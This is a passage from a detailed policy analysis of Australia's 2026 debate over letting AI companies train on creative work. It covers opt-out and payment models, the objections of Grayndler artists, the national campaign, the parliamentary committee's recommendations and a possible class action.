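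Britain therefore has no results from using an opt-out. The main lesson for Australia is that British officials who initially favoured an opt-out could not show that it would attract much investment, and found that the tools it depended on were not ready.

### The case for opting out

The best argument for an opt-out is that asking everyone for permission can cost more than the permission is worth. Suppose a developer wants to train on ten million web pages, and finding and contacting each owner costs $3. The developer would spend $30 million even if every owner agreed for free. With an opt-out, it would need only a program that checks for refusals. Biga makes this argument for the European system, which lets developers avoid negotiating a licence for every item.

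The saving could matter most to small companies. The British report notes that large developers may be better able than small ones to take advantage of other countries' laws. A strict rule in Australia could therefore hold back a local startup more than it would OpenAI. An opt-out alone would help the startup, but one combined with the proposed quota might not, if the startup had to sign as many licensing deals as a company hundreds of times its size.

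An opt-out would also let developers use works whose owners they cannot find, such as old stories posted under a screen name. But it would let them use the Newtown illustrator's work too if she did nothing, even though her name and email address are on her website.

Parliament could instead allow training only on works whose owners a developer has searched for and failed to find, much as the 2026 reform does for universities and cultural institutions. The illustrator would keep her automatic right to refuse. But a developer would have to search for the owner of every page, which would bring back most of the cost an opt-out is supposed to save.

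Biga adds that copyright still applies to what a trained model produces, so artists keep some protection even if they do not opt out. That protection would not cover new pictures in the illustrator's style, which may be the greater threat to her income.

Opt-out tools may also improve. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a new signal for refusing AI training, as Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic wrote the proposal. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet technical standards, had begun work in this area almost two years earlier. A website owner could refuse all four companies with one entry in robots.txt, without looking up their crawlers' names. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes that the signal governs how companies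 use content, not whether their bots can reach it. An illustrator should therefore be able to refuse training and still appear in search results.

This would fix two problems with robots.txt and partly provide the standardised, machine-readable refusals that Biga thinks an opt-out needs. But *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that companies would follow the signal voluntarily and that the four have given different start dates. Australia could make the signal binding on companies that train there. The illustrator could then rely on it for her own website, but she would still have to ask the café to use it, and it would not protect the drawing in the magazine.

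## October 2026: artists and creative businesses in Grayndler object

Real artists from the same electorate as the invented Newtown illustrator criticised the proposals in a Guardian Australia report. It was published early on Sunday 1 November 2026 in Sydney, which was still 31 October in London. The report's headline, reproduced in Cedar News' *Disquiet grows in Albanese’s back yard as Grayndler artists unite* (2026), was about Grayndler's artists uniting against an "insane" AI proposal.

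"Unite" was probably too strong a word. EconoTimes, which summarised the report the same morning, wrote that it profiled individuals rather than a formal campaign. Lu Campbell-Smith, a designer, called the requirement to opt out "outrageous". H Morgan-Harris, an author and curator who also runs an artist-led exhibition space, said creative workers are "the first to be thrown under the bus".

Campbell-Smith objected to the opt-out itself, so a larger fund or a tougher licensing quota would probably not resolve the objection. Morgan-Harris seems to have meant that the government puts artists behind other interests, presumably investment in data centres. A scheme that treated artists better might partly address that complaint.

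EconoTimes doesn't mention a local petition or meeting, or a reply from Albanese. Public submissions on the proposals had already closed, but Rowland had said discussions with stakeholders would continue, so the artists could still hope to influence the result.

The report is good evidence that some artists in the prime minister's electorate were angry, but it doesn't show how many were or whether the rest agreed with them. When Screenrights surveyed its film and television members in 2025, most respondents were open to licensing their work for AI, and about a third were not. Grayndler's artists may be just as divided.

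### The Guardian's own interest

The Guardian had a stake in the dispute because it owns the copyright in a large archive of journalism, some of which OpenAI can show in ChatGPT under a deal announced in February 2025. The Guardian also supports "Not theirs to take", a national campaign against the change, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). The campaign asks people to sign a petition and write to their local member, who in Grayndler is Albanese.

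The two proposals could both hurt and help the Guardian. Its website is free to read, so unless it put its journalism behind a barrier and changed how it reaches readers, it would have to rely on robots.txt or a similar signal to keep AI companies out. But a company trying to meet a licensing quota would be glad to sign a well-known publisher, and the Guardian's existing OpenAI deal might count towards the quota. A designer who works alone is much less likely to sell a licence.

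This is a reason to be careful about the choice of people quoted, though not to doubt the quotations themselves. A newspaper that opposes a policy may look harder for its critics than for its supporters, and an artist who would gladly take a payment from AI companies is less likely to have a strong opinion to offer a reporter. EconoTimes mentions no local artist who liked either model, and gave its own article the milder headline that "some" Grayndler artists "question" the options.

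### The electorate

Grayndler covers 34 square kilometres of Sydney's inner west, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Profile of the electoral division of Grayndler (NSW)* (2025). Anthony Albanese's *Grayndler Electorate Profile*, which predates the latest boundary change, lists Balmain, Leichhardt, Petersham and Enmore among the electorate's suburbs, along with parts of Newtown and Marrickville.

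The Guardian reported that the electorate had more than 3,000 cultural and creative businesses, and that 10% of local workers were in those fields, compared with 4.2% nationally. EconoTimes repeated the figures without a source or a year. They probably come from Creative Australia's *Electorate profiles* (2022), an online tool that gives business counts and workforce shares for every federal electorate.

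If so, they are about five years old. The tool's latest business counts are from June 2021, and its employment figures come from the census that August. Sydney was then in lockdown and its theatres and music venues were closed, so the census may have missed some people who normally work in the arts. The tool also uses 2022 election boundaries, and Grayndler's have changed since.

A "business" in these figures can be a single artist, because Creative Australia includes sole traders. The definition of creative work is also broad and includes architects and advertising agencies. Some of the 3,000 businesses may have little to lose from AI training, and others may use AI every day. The figure is a rough count of local businesses in the affected industries, and doesn't measure how many of them object.

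The national figure could instead come from a newer count. The Bureau of Communications, Arts and Regional Research's *At a glance* (2025) estimates that 591,302 Australians, about 4.2% of everyone employed, had their main job in cultural and creative work in 2023–24. But that total includes 107,341 people in other occupations at creative companies, such as accountants at record labels. Without them, the share falls to about 3.4%. If the Guardian's local figure left such people out and its national figure included them, the difference between Grayndler and the rest of the country would be larger than the newspaper reported.

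Local government figures suggest the 10% is about right. Inner West Council's *Creative Inner West*, its cultural strategy for 2022 to 2025, says that one in ten residents works in the creative sector. It also says creative industries employ 6,500 people in the area and contribute $1.4 billion a year to the local economy. However, the council may have used the same census, and its area does not exactly match the electorate, which also includes part of neighbouring Burwood.

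Inner West Council's *Cultural planning* puts the local share of "core creatives", including writers, musicians and visual artists, at almost four times the Greater Sydney average. These are the people whose work AI companies most obviously want to copy. Few electorates have so many artists living so close together, although The Guardian could have found worried artists in any Australian city.

### Consent

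Campbell-Smith's complaint about having to opt out applies to both models, since neither requires a company to ask before training on someone's work. ArtsHub's *An opt‑out system for AI companies to access creative works doesn’t gel* (2026), an analysis from The Conversation, likewise argues that an opt-out impedes creators' rights under the Copyright Act by forcing them to act to protect those rights.

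That is true of the present Act, but Parliament can amend it, so the change could conflict with existing law and still be a good idea. Opponents also have to show that the present rule, under which silence counts as refusal, is better than the alternative.

For an artist like Campbell-Smith, there is a strong case that it is. The company knows it wants to train a model and what it wants to copy, while the artist may know neither. The case is weaker for an anonymous web page, but both September proposals would apply the same default to a working designer's portfolio and an abandoned blog.

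Someone who thinks a company should have to ask an artist's permission would probably not be satisfied by the defence that the artist still has control because they can block a use.

### Payment

The two models differ most on money. Under the quota model, a Grayndler designer could complain that she would be paid nothing unless she got one of the deals. Under the central payment model, she could complain about how much she was paid and who decided the amount.

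The amount could be small. Nobody has published a budget for the central body, but even the industry's reported $350 million a year would come to about $590 each if split equally among everyone in the Bureau of Communications, Arts and Regional Research's count. A fund that paid only people whose work had been copied would pay each of them more.

Even a small payment might matter in Grayndler. Inner West Council told the federal government that rising living costs and a shrinking supply of creative spaces were making it harder for artists to live and work locally and to sustain long careers. Artists who are struggling to pay rent have good reason to resent companies that use their work for free, but also to prefer a modest payment to a right of refusal that has never earned them anything. The artists with the least money may therefore not be the firmest opponents of the central payment model.

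However, a licence fee would not make up for commissions lost to AI. EconoTimes illustrated its article about the Grayndler artists with an AI-generated picture of an artist sketching in a Newtown studio. A news site might once have paid a photographer or illustrator for that picture. Keeping a local artist's work out of training would not have saved that commission either, unless enough other artists had done the same to make the image generator noticeably worse.

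The national open letter that ARIA published rejects any "discretionary arrangement on the platform's terms". That phrase fits the fund the industry had offered better than it fits the central payment model, which Parliament would presumably write into law. Companies could not then stop paying at will, though a later government could cut the rate.

### Practical burden

Both models depend on digital protection, so both would give artists more to do. Hingle (2026), in *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use*, describes a survey of 203 professional artists, most of them illustrators, in which 75% wanted to block AI crawlers. Only a fraction of artists do so, even on platforms that offer the option. The researchers recruited people through Discord channels and professional networks, where artists who dislike AI may be easier to find, so the 75% may be too high. The gap between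 wanting to block crawlers and doing it is harder to attribute to recruitment. Under an opt-out law, artists who want to block crawlers but haven't done so would be wrongly treated as willing.

The work would be harder for someone who runs an exhibition space, as Morgan-Harris does, than for an artist handling only her own pictures. Consider a hypothetical space that shows 40 artists a year and puts photographs of every exhibition on its website. Some of the artists want nothing to do with AI, others would welcome the money, and a few don't reply to emails. The space controls the site's robots.txt file, but the artists generally own the copyright in their works, and the photographer may own the copyright in the photographs.

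If the space blocks AI crawlers from the whole site, the willing artists may lose their share of a central payment, but if it does nothing, a company may train on work by artists who would have refused. It could give each artist a separate page and block only the pages of those who refuse, but it would have to ask everyone first and keep a list of their answers up to date. In effect, the space would be collecting permissions, a job the law now gives to the AI company.

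The government could do more to meet this objection than any other. Australians can add their number to the national Do Not Call Register once, for free, and most telemarketers must then stop calling them. A register of creative work could do much the same for artists, though matching pictures is harder than matching phone numbers. Campbell-Smith might still call it outrageous, because artists would still have to register to opt out.

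### Trust

Morgan-Harris's remark about the bus reflects a loss of trust in the government as much as dislike of either model. In October 2025 Rowland told Parliament that the arts had "two great champions" in Albanese and Tony Burke, the arts minister. In July 2026 Albanese promised artists control, which AdNews reported as a pledge to strengthen copyright law. Two months later his government proposed in its slides to let companies train on creative work by default.

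The Digital Creators Coalition wrote to Albanese on 2 November, a day after the Guardian's report appeared in Sydney, and quoted his July promise. It complained that the government appeared to have reversed its position "in the span of a month and with no material change of fact". The gap was two months, but the claim of no material change is fairer. The industry's reported offer and its warnings about investment were already public when Albanese made his promise, so they do not explain why the government would later consider something that seemed to contradict it.

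Artists had good reason to read Albanese's speech as a firm commitment, because he used the word "theft" and promised that the law would spell it out. Ministers could reply that a consultation option is not a decision, or that people had read too much into the speech. Shortly before he gave it, Guardian Australia reported that it would be "more vision statement than detailed policy announcement".

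Artists would still need to trust the system after the law changed. An artist who opted out would have to trust that companies had obeyed, which she could rarely check. One who relied on the central payment model would have to trust that the body had counted her work properly and that a later government would not cut the payments. An artist who already feels misled is less likely to trust either model, so the way the government introduced them may have made both harder for artists to accept.

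### Albanese's seat

Albanese is in little danger of losing Grayndler over copyright. Labor has held the electorate since its creation in 1949, and Albanese has represented it since 1996. Australian voters rank the candidates, and the final count is between the last two remaining. In 2025 Albanese won 66.86% of that count against Hannah Thomas of the Greens, according to the Wikipedia article *Division of Grayndler*. The swing towards him was 2.89 percentage points.

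Albanese would lose only if about 18,700 people, a quarter of those who preferred him to Thomas, switched sides. If creative workers are 10% of the electorate's voters, there are about 11,100 of them. Even if all of them had backed him in 2025 and then switched to the Greens, he would still win by about 15,200 votes. Their friends and families might join them, but many creative workers presumably did not vote for him, and many who did would care more about housing or hospitals than copyright.

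A popular independent could threaten Albanese more than the Greens do. Some Liberal voters who rank Albanese above the Greens might rank an independent above him, especially one who ran on an issue where the Liberals also oppose the government. EconoTimes' summary of the Guardian's report mentions no such candidate, and the next election is not due until 2028.

Labor is more vulnerable in some other electorates where artists live. In 2025 it narrowly held Wills, in Melbourne's inner north, against the Greens, and it won the neighbouring seat of Melbourne from their leader, Adam Bandt. A loss of votes too small to matter in Grayndler could decide a seat like Wills, but only if a fair number of people there vote on copyright.

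Artists probably have more influence through Parliament and the cabinet than through the vote in Grayndler. Labor does not have a majority in the Senate, so it would need the Greens or the opposition to pass a copyright bill. The Greens' Sarah Hanson-Young had attacked an exception in 2025, and Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, had attacked the September proposals. Labor's own ministers were divided, and angry artists in the prime minister's electorate gave the ministers who wanted to keep the existing protections another argument.

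## October to December 2026: the national campaign, the parliamentary report and a possible class action

The Grayndler artists joined a protest that had already spread beyond Australia. On 19 October 2026, 62 organisations and one academic signed a letter to Albanese that the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' group, put online. They included the Authors Guild, the Recording Industry Association of America, and newspaper associations in Argentina, Brazil and Poland. Only two were Australian, one representing country newspapers and the other independent record labels. The signatories asked Albanese to reject a central fund, a licensing quota and extended collective licensing.

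Three days later the Creators' Rights Alliance announced that all 23 of its British member organisations had signed a letter of their own. They wanted companies to get artists' permission first. On 2 November the Digital Creators Coalition, whose members work in fields including film, music, illustration and news, asked Australia to let licensing markets develop without interference. It objected even to schemes that would pay artists, because a right to payment is worth less than a right to refuse.

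The News/Media Alliance letter therefore rejects extended collective licensing, which some Australian film-makers want. Screenrights asked for it in 2025 because its members struggled to arrange licences alone. Large publishers and record companies need it less because they can negotiate for themselves.

### Could Australia become a copyright haven?

All three letters raised treaties or the effect on artists in other countries. A company could copy a British illustrator's pictures to a server in Sydney, train a model there with Parliament's permission, and then sell the model in London. British copyright law would not cover the copying, and after the Getty ruling the illustrator would also struggle to argue that the imported model was an infringing copy. The News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories called this a way to "launder infringement worldwide".

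The Digital Creators Coalition predicted almost the opposite. It said the European Union and the United States would shut out models trained under the new rules, so an Australian AI industry would have trouble exporting anything. Both groups can't be right about the same market, because nobody would train a model in Sydney to get around copyright elsewhere if they couldn't sell it.

At present the first prediction seems more likely to hold for Britain, while Europe is harder to predict. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models there to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs, wherever they did the training. This gives the coalition some support, but it falls well short of a ban on Australian models.

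Japan and Singapore already allow much commercial training without permission or payment, so Australia would not be the first haven either. A scheme that made companies pay and honour refusals would be stricter than their rules, though a quota that companies could fill cheaply might not be much stricter.

The coalition made a stronger argument when it quoted Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association. Nasscom had warned India's government that legislating without first studying the market could displace "commercial arrangements that are quietly working". Technology lobbies rarely argue against making training data easier to get, and Nasscom's advice resembles what the Productivity Commission told Australia in December 2025. But the coalition overstated the commission's advice by describing it as a three-year delay before Australia created exemptions, when the commission had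 proposed only a possible review.

### The campaign at home

In November the music licensing body APRA launched "Not theirs to take", the campaign that The Guardian supports. The Point lists the Australian Society of Authors and ARIA among the campaign's other backers. The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, a think tank whose coverage of the dispute has firmly supported the artists.

Paul Dempsey, who sings in Something for Kate, told the institute's podcast that Australia could become "a kind of laundering haven", according to The Point's *‘A tax haven for cultural content’* (2026). He said someone in the United States had already scraped his band's entire catalogue. He also called Australia "kind of the last place" where AI companies thought they could get the law changed, after failing in Britain and the United States. Britain did retreat, but American companies may not need new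 legislation if judges accept that training is fair use.

Keeping the current Australian rules would not remove his songs from an American dataset. His argument about the future was stronger. Musicians already sell licences "every day of the week", so he saw no reason to give one kind of buyer a discount.

The International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers, a worldwide federation of collecting societies, also wrote to Albanese with "grave concerns". It feared that other governments would copy whatever Australia did.

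In early December, cartoonists published an open letter urging the government not to weaken copyright. More than 400 cartoon and comic creators signed it in four days, according to The Point's *‘Disbelief and anger’* (2026). That is a lot for a small profession, although the count doesn't show how many disagreed. The signatories complained that the government was holding confidential briefings on copyright and had not consulted them.

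Cathy Wilcox, who leads the Australian Cartoonists Association, compared AI companies to someone who takes goods from a shop because paying is too difficult. The comparison fits the work of a named cartoonist with a website better than an anonymous web page.

Jess Harwood raised a more practical problem, on which she said there was "absolutely no clarity". She usually sells exclusive licences, which give a client the sole right to use a drawing in agreed ways, and she charges much more to hand over the copyright. If a magazine bought an exclusive licence to one of her cartoons and an AI company then trained on it by default, Harwood and the magazine might disagree about which of them could have blocked the training or should receive any payment. Neither September model, as published, resolves this.

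### An exemption for music

In mid-November the *Australian Financial Review* reported that the government was considering exempting music from its changes. Companies would still have to ask musicians for permission, but could train AI on other creative work under the new rules. The music industry rejected the idea, and Pocock called it a "divide and conquer strategy".

Musicians appeared to be turning down what they had asked for. They may have refused the exemption out of loyalty to writers and artists, or because they expected a later government to remove it. It might also have protected less than it seemed to. Lyrics have their own copyright, so an exemption for "music" would need careful drafting to keep companies from training on the words. Film scores and album covers would raise similar problems.

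The report suggests that the government could treat different kinds of work differently. There is a reasonable case for this, because music has a few large catalogues and well-organised collecting societies, so AI developers can find someone to negotiate with much more easily than they can for images. But exempting music on those grounds would give the strongest protection to the artists who are already best represented and leave out others, including cartoonists.

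### What the public thinks

On 26 October ARIA released a poll by the research firm RedBridge under the headline *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech*. ARIA represents record companies and was campaigning against the change, so it had good reason to want this result. The result may still be roughly right, since few people like changing a law to help big technology companies.

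The poll is less informative about the choice before the government. Someone could oppose a change "for big tech" and still support a fund that paid artists, or think an opt-out was fair if it was easy to use. Pollsters would learn more by describing both September models and the present law in neutral words, mentioning the possible investment, and asking people to choose. "Not theirs to take" also invites people to answer a poll about creators' relationship to their work, and the campaign's own supporters are the most likely to respond.

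### The parties and the companies

The Coalition, the conservative opposition, seemed to be on both sides. In September its shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, had attacked the government's plan as an exception with an opt-out. In November a headline reproduced in Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) said the two main parties had united.

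These positions can be reconciled, because the support came through a parliamentary inquiry that backed a new way of compensating artists. A Coalition senator could want AI companies to pay artists and still vote against letting them train on the work of anyone who has not objected. So the headline is weak evidence that the Coalition would pass either September model.

A Startup Daily opinion piece quoted the Greens' Sarah Hanson-Young as saying Labor "must not sell out Australian creators, journalists and our environment". Data centres use a lot of electricity and water, so the Greens could oppose a deal with AI companies even if it satisfied artists.

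Among the independents, Sophie Scamps had already defended the existing law, and Pocock remained the government's most persistent critic. In June, Ayres had accused him of "reckless speculation" over the whistleblower's claims. That accusation became harder to defend in September, when Pocock tabled the government's own slides.

Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that it understood the government was considering "some sort of conditional approval", close to a statutory authorisation with conditions attached, according to The Point. Under such an arrangement, no artist or collecting society could refuse a company that had met the conditions. Rod Sims, the former competition regulator, was partly responding to this news when he warned that Australia could become a copyright "tax haven".

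The writer in Startup Daily, whose own industry relies on AI tools, thought the argument about permission was already over because the models exist and everyone uses them. The only question left, in the writer's view, was whether the Australians whose work went into the models would "ever see a dollar". The writer also teased Pocock for using AI himself. But people can use a product and still object to how a company made it, and permission still matters for work that companies have not yet copied.

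### The parliamentary committee

Both houses of Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). The Labor MP Jo Briskey chaired it, and the Liberal senator Jonno Duniam helped to lead it. The committee had until 30 November to cover the whole of AI policy, from safety to jobs, so it could spend only part of its time on copyright.

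On 13 October the committee sent Albanese early advice in an open letter of more than six pages. Members urged him to change copyright settings so that creators would be paid and keep control of their work. Briskey said that not all members agreed with the overall approach, but that all had agreed on the letter.

Pocock then alleged that Albanese's office had vetted the inquiry's letter. The news agency AAP saw a marked-up copy in which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently.

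The marked copy is good evidence that Albanese's office saw the advice before he officially received it. It doesn't show that anyone changed the advice as a result, and Pocock himself said the chair had had no time to consider changes. Still, artists who already distrusted the government had some reason to wonder how freely its Labor members would criticise the September models.

### Recommendation 31

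The committee tabled its final report on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Bansal, the committee asks the government in Recommendation 31 to make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rights holders to be paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. In related recommendations, it calls for transparency about training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses.

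If Bansal's summary follows the committee's wording closely, Recommendation 31 is narrower than it sounds. Large language models work mainly with text, though many can now handle pictures. A company training a dedicated image or song generator might therefore argue that the recommendation does not cover it, and the invented Newtown illustrator could lose out as a result.

The words "in Australia" matter even more, because the recommendation would not bring artists any money for the leading models, which companies trained overseas.

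Bansal points out that the committee also did not say how payment would work. Its wording could mean a better licensing market, in which artists can still refuse to license their work, or a compulsory fund, in which they can't. It is also unclear what the penalties would be for. A court can punish a company for failing to pay only once the law sets how much it owes and to whom. Bansal adds that the committee wanted to strengthen copyright and keep Australia attractive to AI investors, but did not resolve the tension between these aims.

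This vagueness helps explain the odd reactions to the report. Cedar News carried a summary saying the music industry still opposed any change. Yet APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. APRA AMCOS could read Recommendation 31 as support for licensing, and a minister who preferred a central fund could also cite it.

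The transparency recommendation might help artists more than the one on payment. An illustrator who could look up her website in a list of a model's sources would know whether she had grounds for complaint. How much this helped would depend on the detail required, since a list of only the largest websites, as in Europe, would rarely include hers. With a searchable record of every page, she could check immediately.

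Protection against AI likenesses is a separate issue because copyright covers a recording of a singer but not the sound of her voice, and a drawing but not the illustrator's face. People in Australia have no general right to control the use of their image or voice, so victims have to rely on other laws, such as those against misleading consumers. A new rule could stop a company selling songs in an imitation of Dempsey's voice, but it probably wouldn't help an illustrator whose style someone had imitated.

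Five technology executives, from companies including the accounting software firm Xero, told Dynamic Business for its article *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* that the report's recommendations were a solid start if the government acted on them. These firms mostly build business software and don't train the largest models, so their approval is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic would accept. None of the recommendations is law, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted, and the government can ignore any of them.

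### Copyright Plus

The University of New South Wales (UNSW) publicised an academic alternative, Copyright Plus, on 28 October. UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) says the framework aims to give Australian creators a fairer deal "without turning back the clock on ...".

Almost anyone in the dispute could support that aim. Anthropic says it wants creators to do well, and most of the creators' groups say they want AI companies to become customers. Copyright Plus should be judged by what would happen to an artist who did nothing. If a company still needed her permission, the framework would be a way to improve licensing, and its supporters would have to show how a developer could deal with millions of small copyright owners. If the company could use her work first and pay her later, the framework would be closer to the central payment model, and Campbell-Smith's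 objection in Grayndler would apply to it too.

It would also need to address models that companies have already trained overseas. An artist could fairly ask whether those companies still owe her something for the copying they have done, even if it may be realistic to accept that nobody can undo it.

### A possible class action

That question may end up in court. On 20 November Shine Lawyers, a large firm that acts for claimants, began investigating a possible class action against AI developers. Bansal reports that it is considering claims against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. The firm is still looking for suitable claimants and evidence, and may decide not to sue.

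A class action in the Federal Court needs at least seven people whose claims are against the same defendant, arise from similar circumstances and share a substantial issue. For example, seven novelists might all claim that a company had copied the same collection of pirated books. The court could then decide for all of them whether the company had copied the collection and whether any defence applied.

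Each novelist would still have to show that she owned the copyright in her book, or held an exclusive licence to it, and that the company had copied all or a substantial part of it without permission. Ownership should be fairly easy to prove, because the law generally presumes that the person named as a book's author wrote it. Copying is harder to prove while companies keep their training data secret. The Federal Court can order a company to hand over documents before a case begins if someone reasonably believes she may have a claim and needs the documents to decide whether to sue. Some datasets have also become known through American lawsuits.

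The case is probably weakest on whether the copying happened in Australia, since all five companies are American and have done most of their known training overseas. A claim about chatbot answers to Australian users, or about data stored on Australian servers, might have a better chance but would cover much less than a claim about training the models.

A copyright owner also has to sue within six years of an infringement, so a case filed at the end of 2026 could not ordinarily cover copying before the end of 2020. That would exclude copying to train some of the earliest large models, but not the models behind the present AI boom.

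The damages for one artist could be small, because a judge may base them on what a reasonable licence would have cost. The Newtown illustrator wanted $10,000 for her 200 pictures and the company offered $200, and a court's figure might be much closer to the company's. Few people would sue over $200, which is the main reason to combine thousands of claims. A court can award additional damages for flagrant copying. Anthropic's American settlement was more generous, but it covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, and many Australian authors never register there.

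### Consent and payment

A lawsuit about consent and a scheme for payment "do not sit comfortably side by side", as Bansal puts it. The conflict is clearest for an artist who would never have agreed. A court can estimate the licence fee that a willing illustrator missed out on, but it has more trouble valuing a licence that the artist would have refused at any price, and Australian judges have sometimes been reluctant to invent a figure. A central fund would send her the same payment as everyone else, which would not address her complaint about consent.

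But the lawsuit might also end in payment. Most class actions settle, and a settlement would probably compensate artists for past copying without letting them keep their work out of the next model. A court could order a company to stop using particular works, but only where the copying is covered by Australian law.

A class action would itself rely on an opt-out, which is awkward for a campaign against opt-outs. Australian law lets lawyers include people in a class action without asking them, and the result binds anyone who fits the description of the group unless they opt out by a date the court sets. The comparison with AI training is only partly fair, because the court supervises how members are notified and must approve any settlement, and the action exists to recover money for them. But the law does sometimes treat silence as agreement when asking everyone would make a useful procedure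 impossible, and defenders of the September models make the same argument about training data.

A new payment scheme need not end the lawsuit. New laws normally apply from the day they start, so a scheme that began in 2027 would not affect claims about earlier copying. The companies would presumably like the scheme to settle those claims too. Parliament could try to cancel the claims, but might then have to compensate the claimants. In 1994 the High Court held in *Georgiadis* that cancelling an injured worker's existing claim against a government-owned telecommunications company took his property, which the constitution allows only on just terms.

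Talk of a scheme could also affect the case. If ministers say that Parliament must change the law before companies can train in Australia, they are more or less agreeing with the claimants that unlicensed training is illegal now. Such statements would not bind a judge or prove that any company had trained there.

### The government's position and timetable

At the start of December the government was reportedly still considering several models, including one with an opt-out. Rowland mainly argued that AI companies were already taking Australian work overseas, where most creators could not afford to sue them. The Point quotes Harwood's reply that this was like abolishing criminal law because crime still exists.

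Rowland is right that a cartoonist with a few thousand dollars at stake can't sensibly hire lawyers in California. But a scheme that covered only training in Australia would help the cartoonist only if it led companies to train models there that they would otherwise have trained elsewhere. This limits her argument, as it did the one Ayres made in July.

Draft legislation should appear in early 2027, according to Bansal. The government also plans to legislate its data centre standards around then, so companies would learn the price of training in Australia and the rules for building data centres there at about the same time. The draft would first show artists how the law would define digital protection, who would have to pay, and whether companies would still need permission.

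The government would probably invite comments on draft legislation before introducing a bill, and a Senate committee might then hold its own inquiry.
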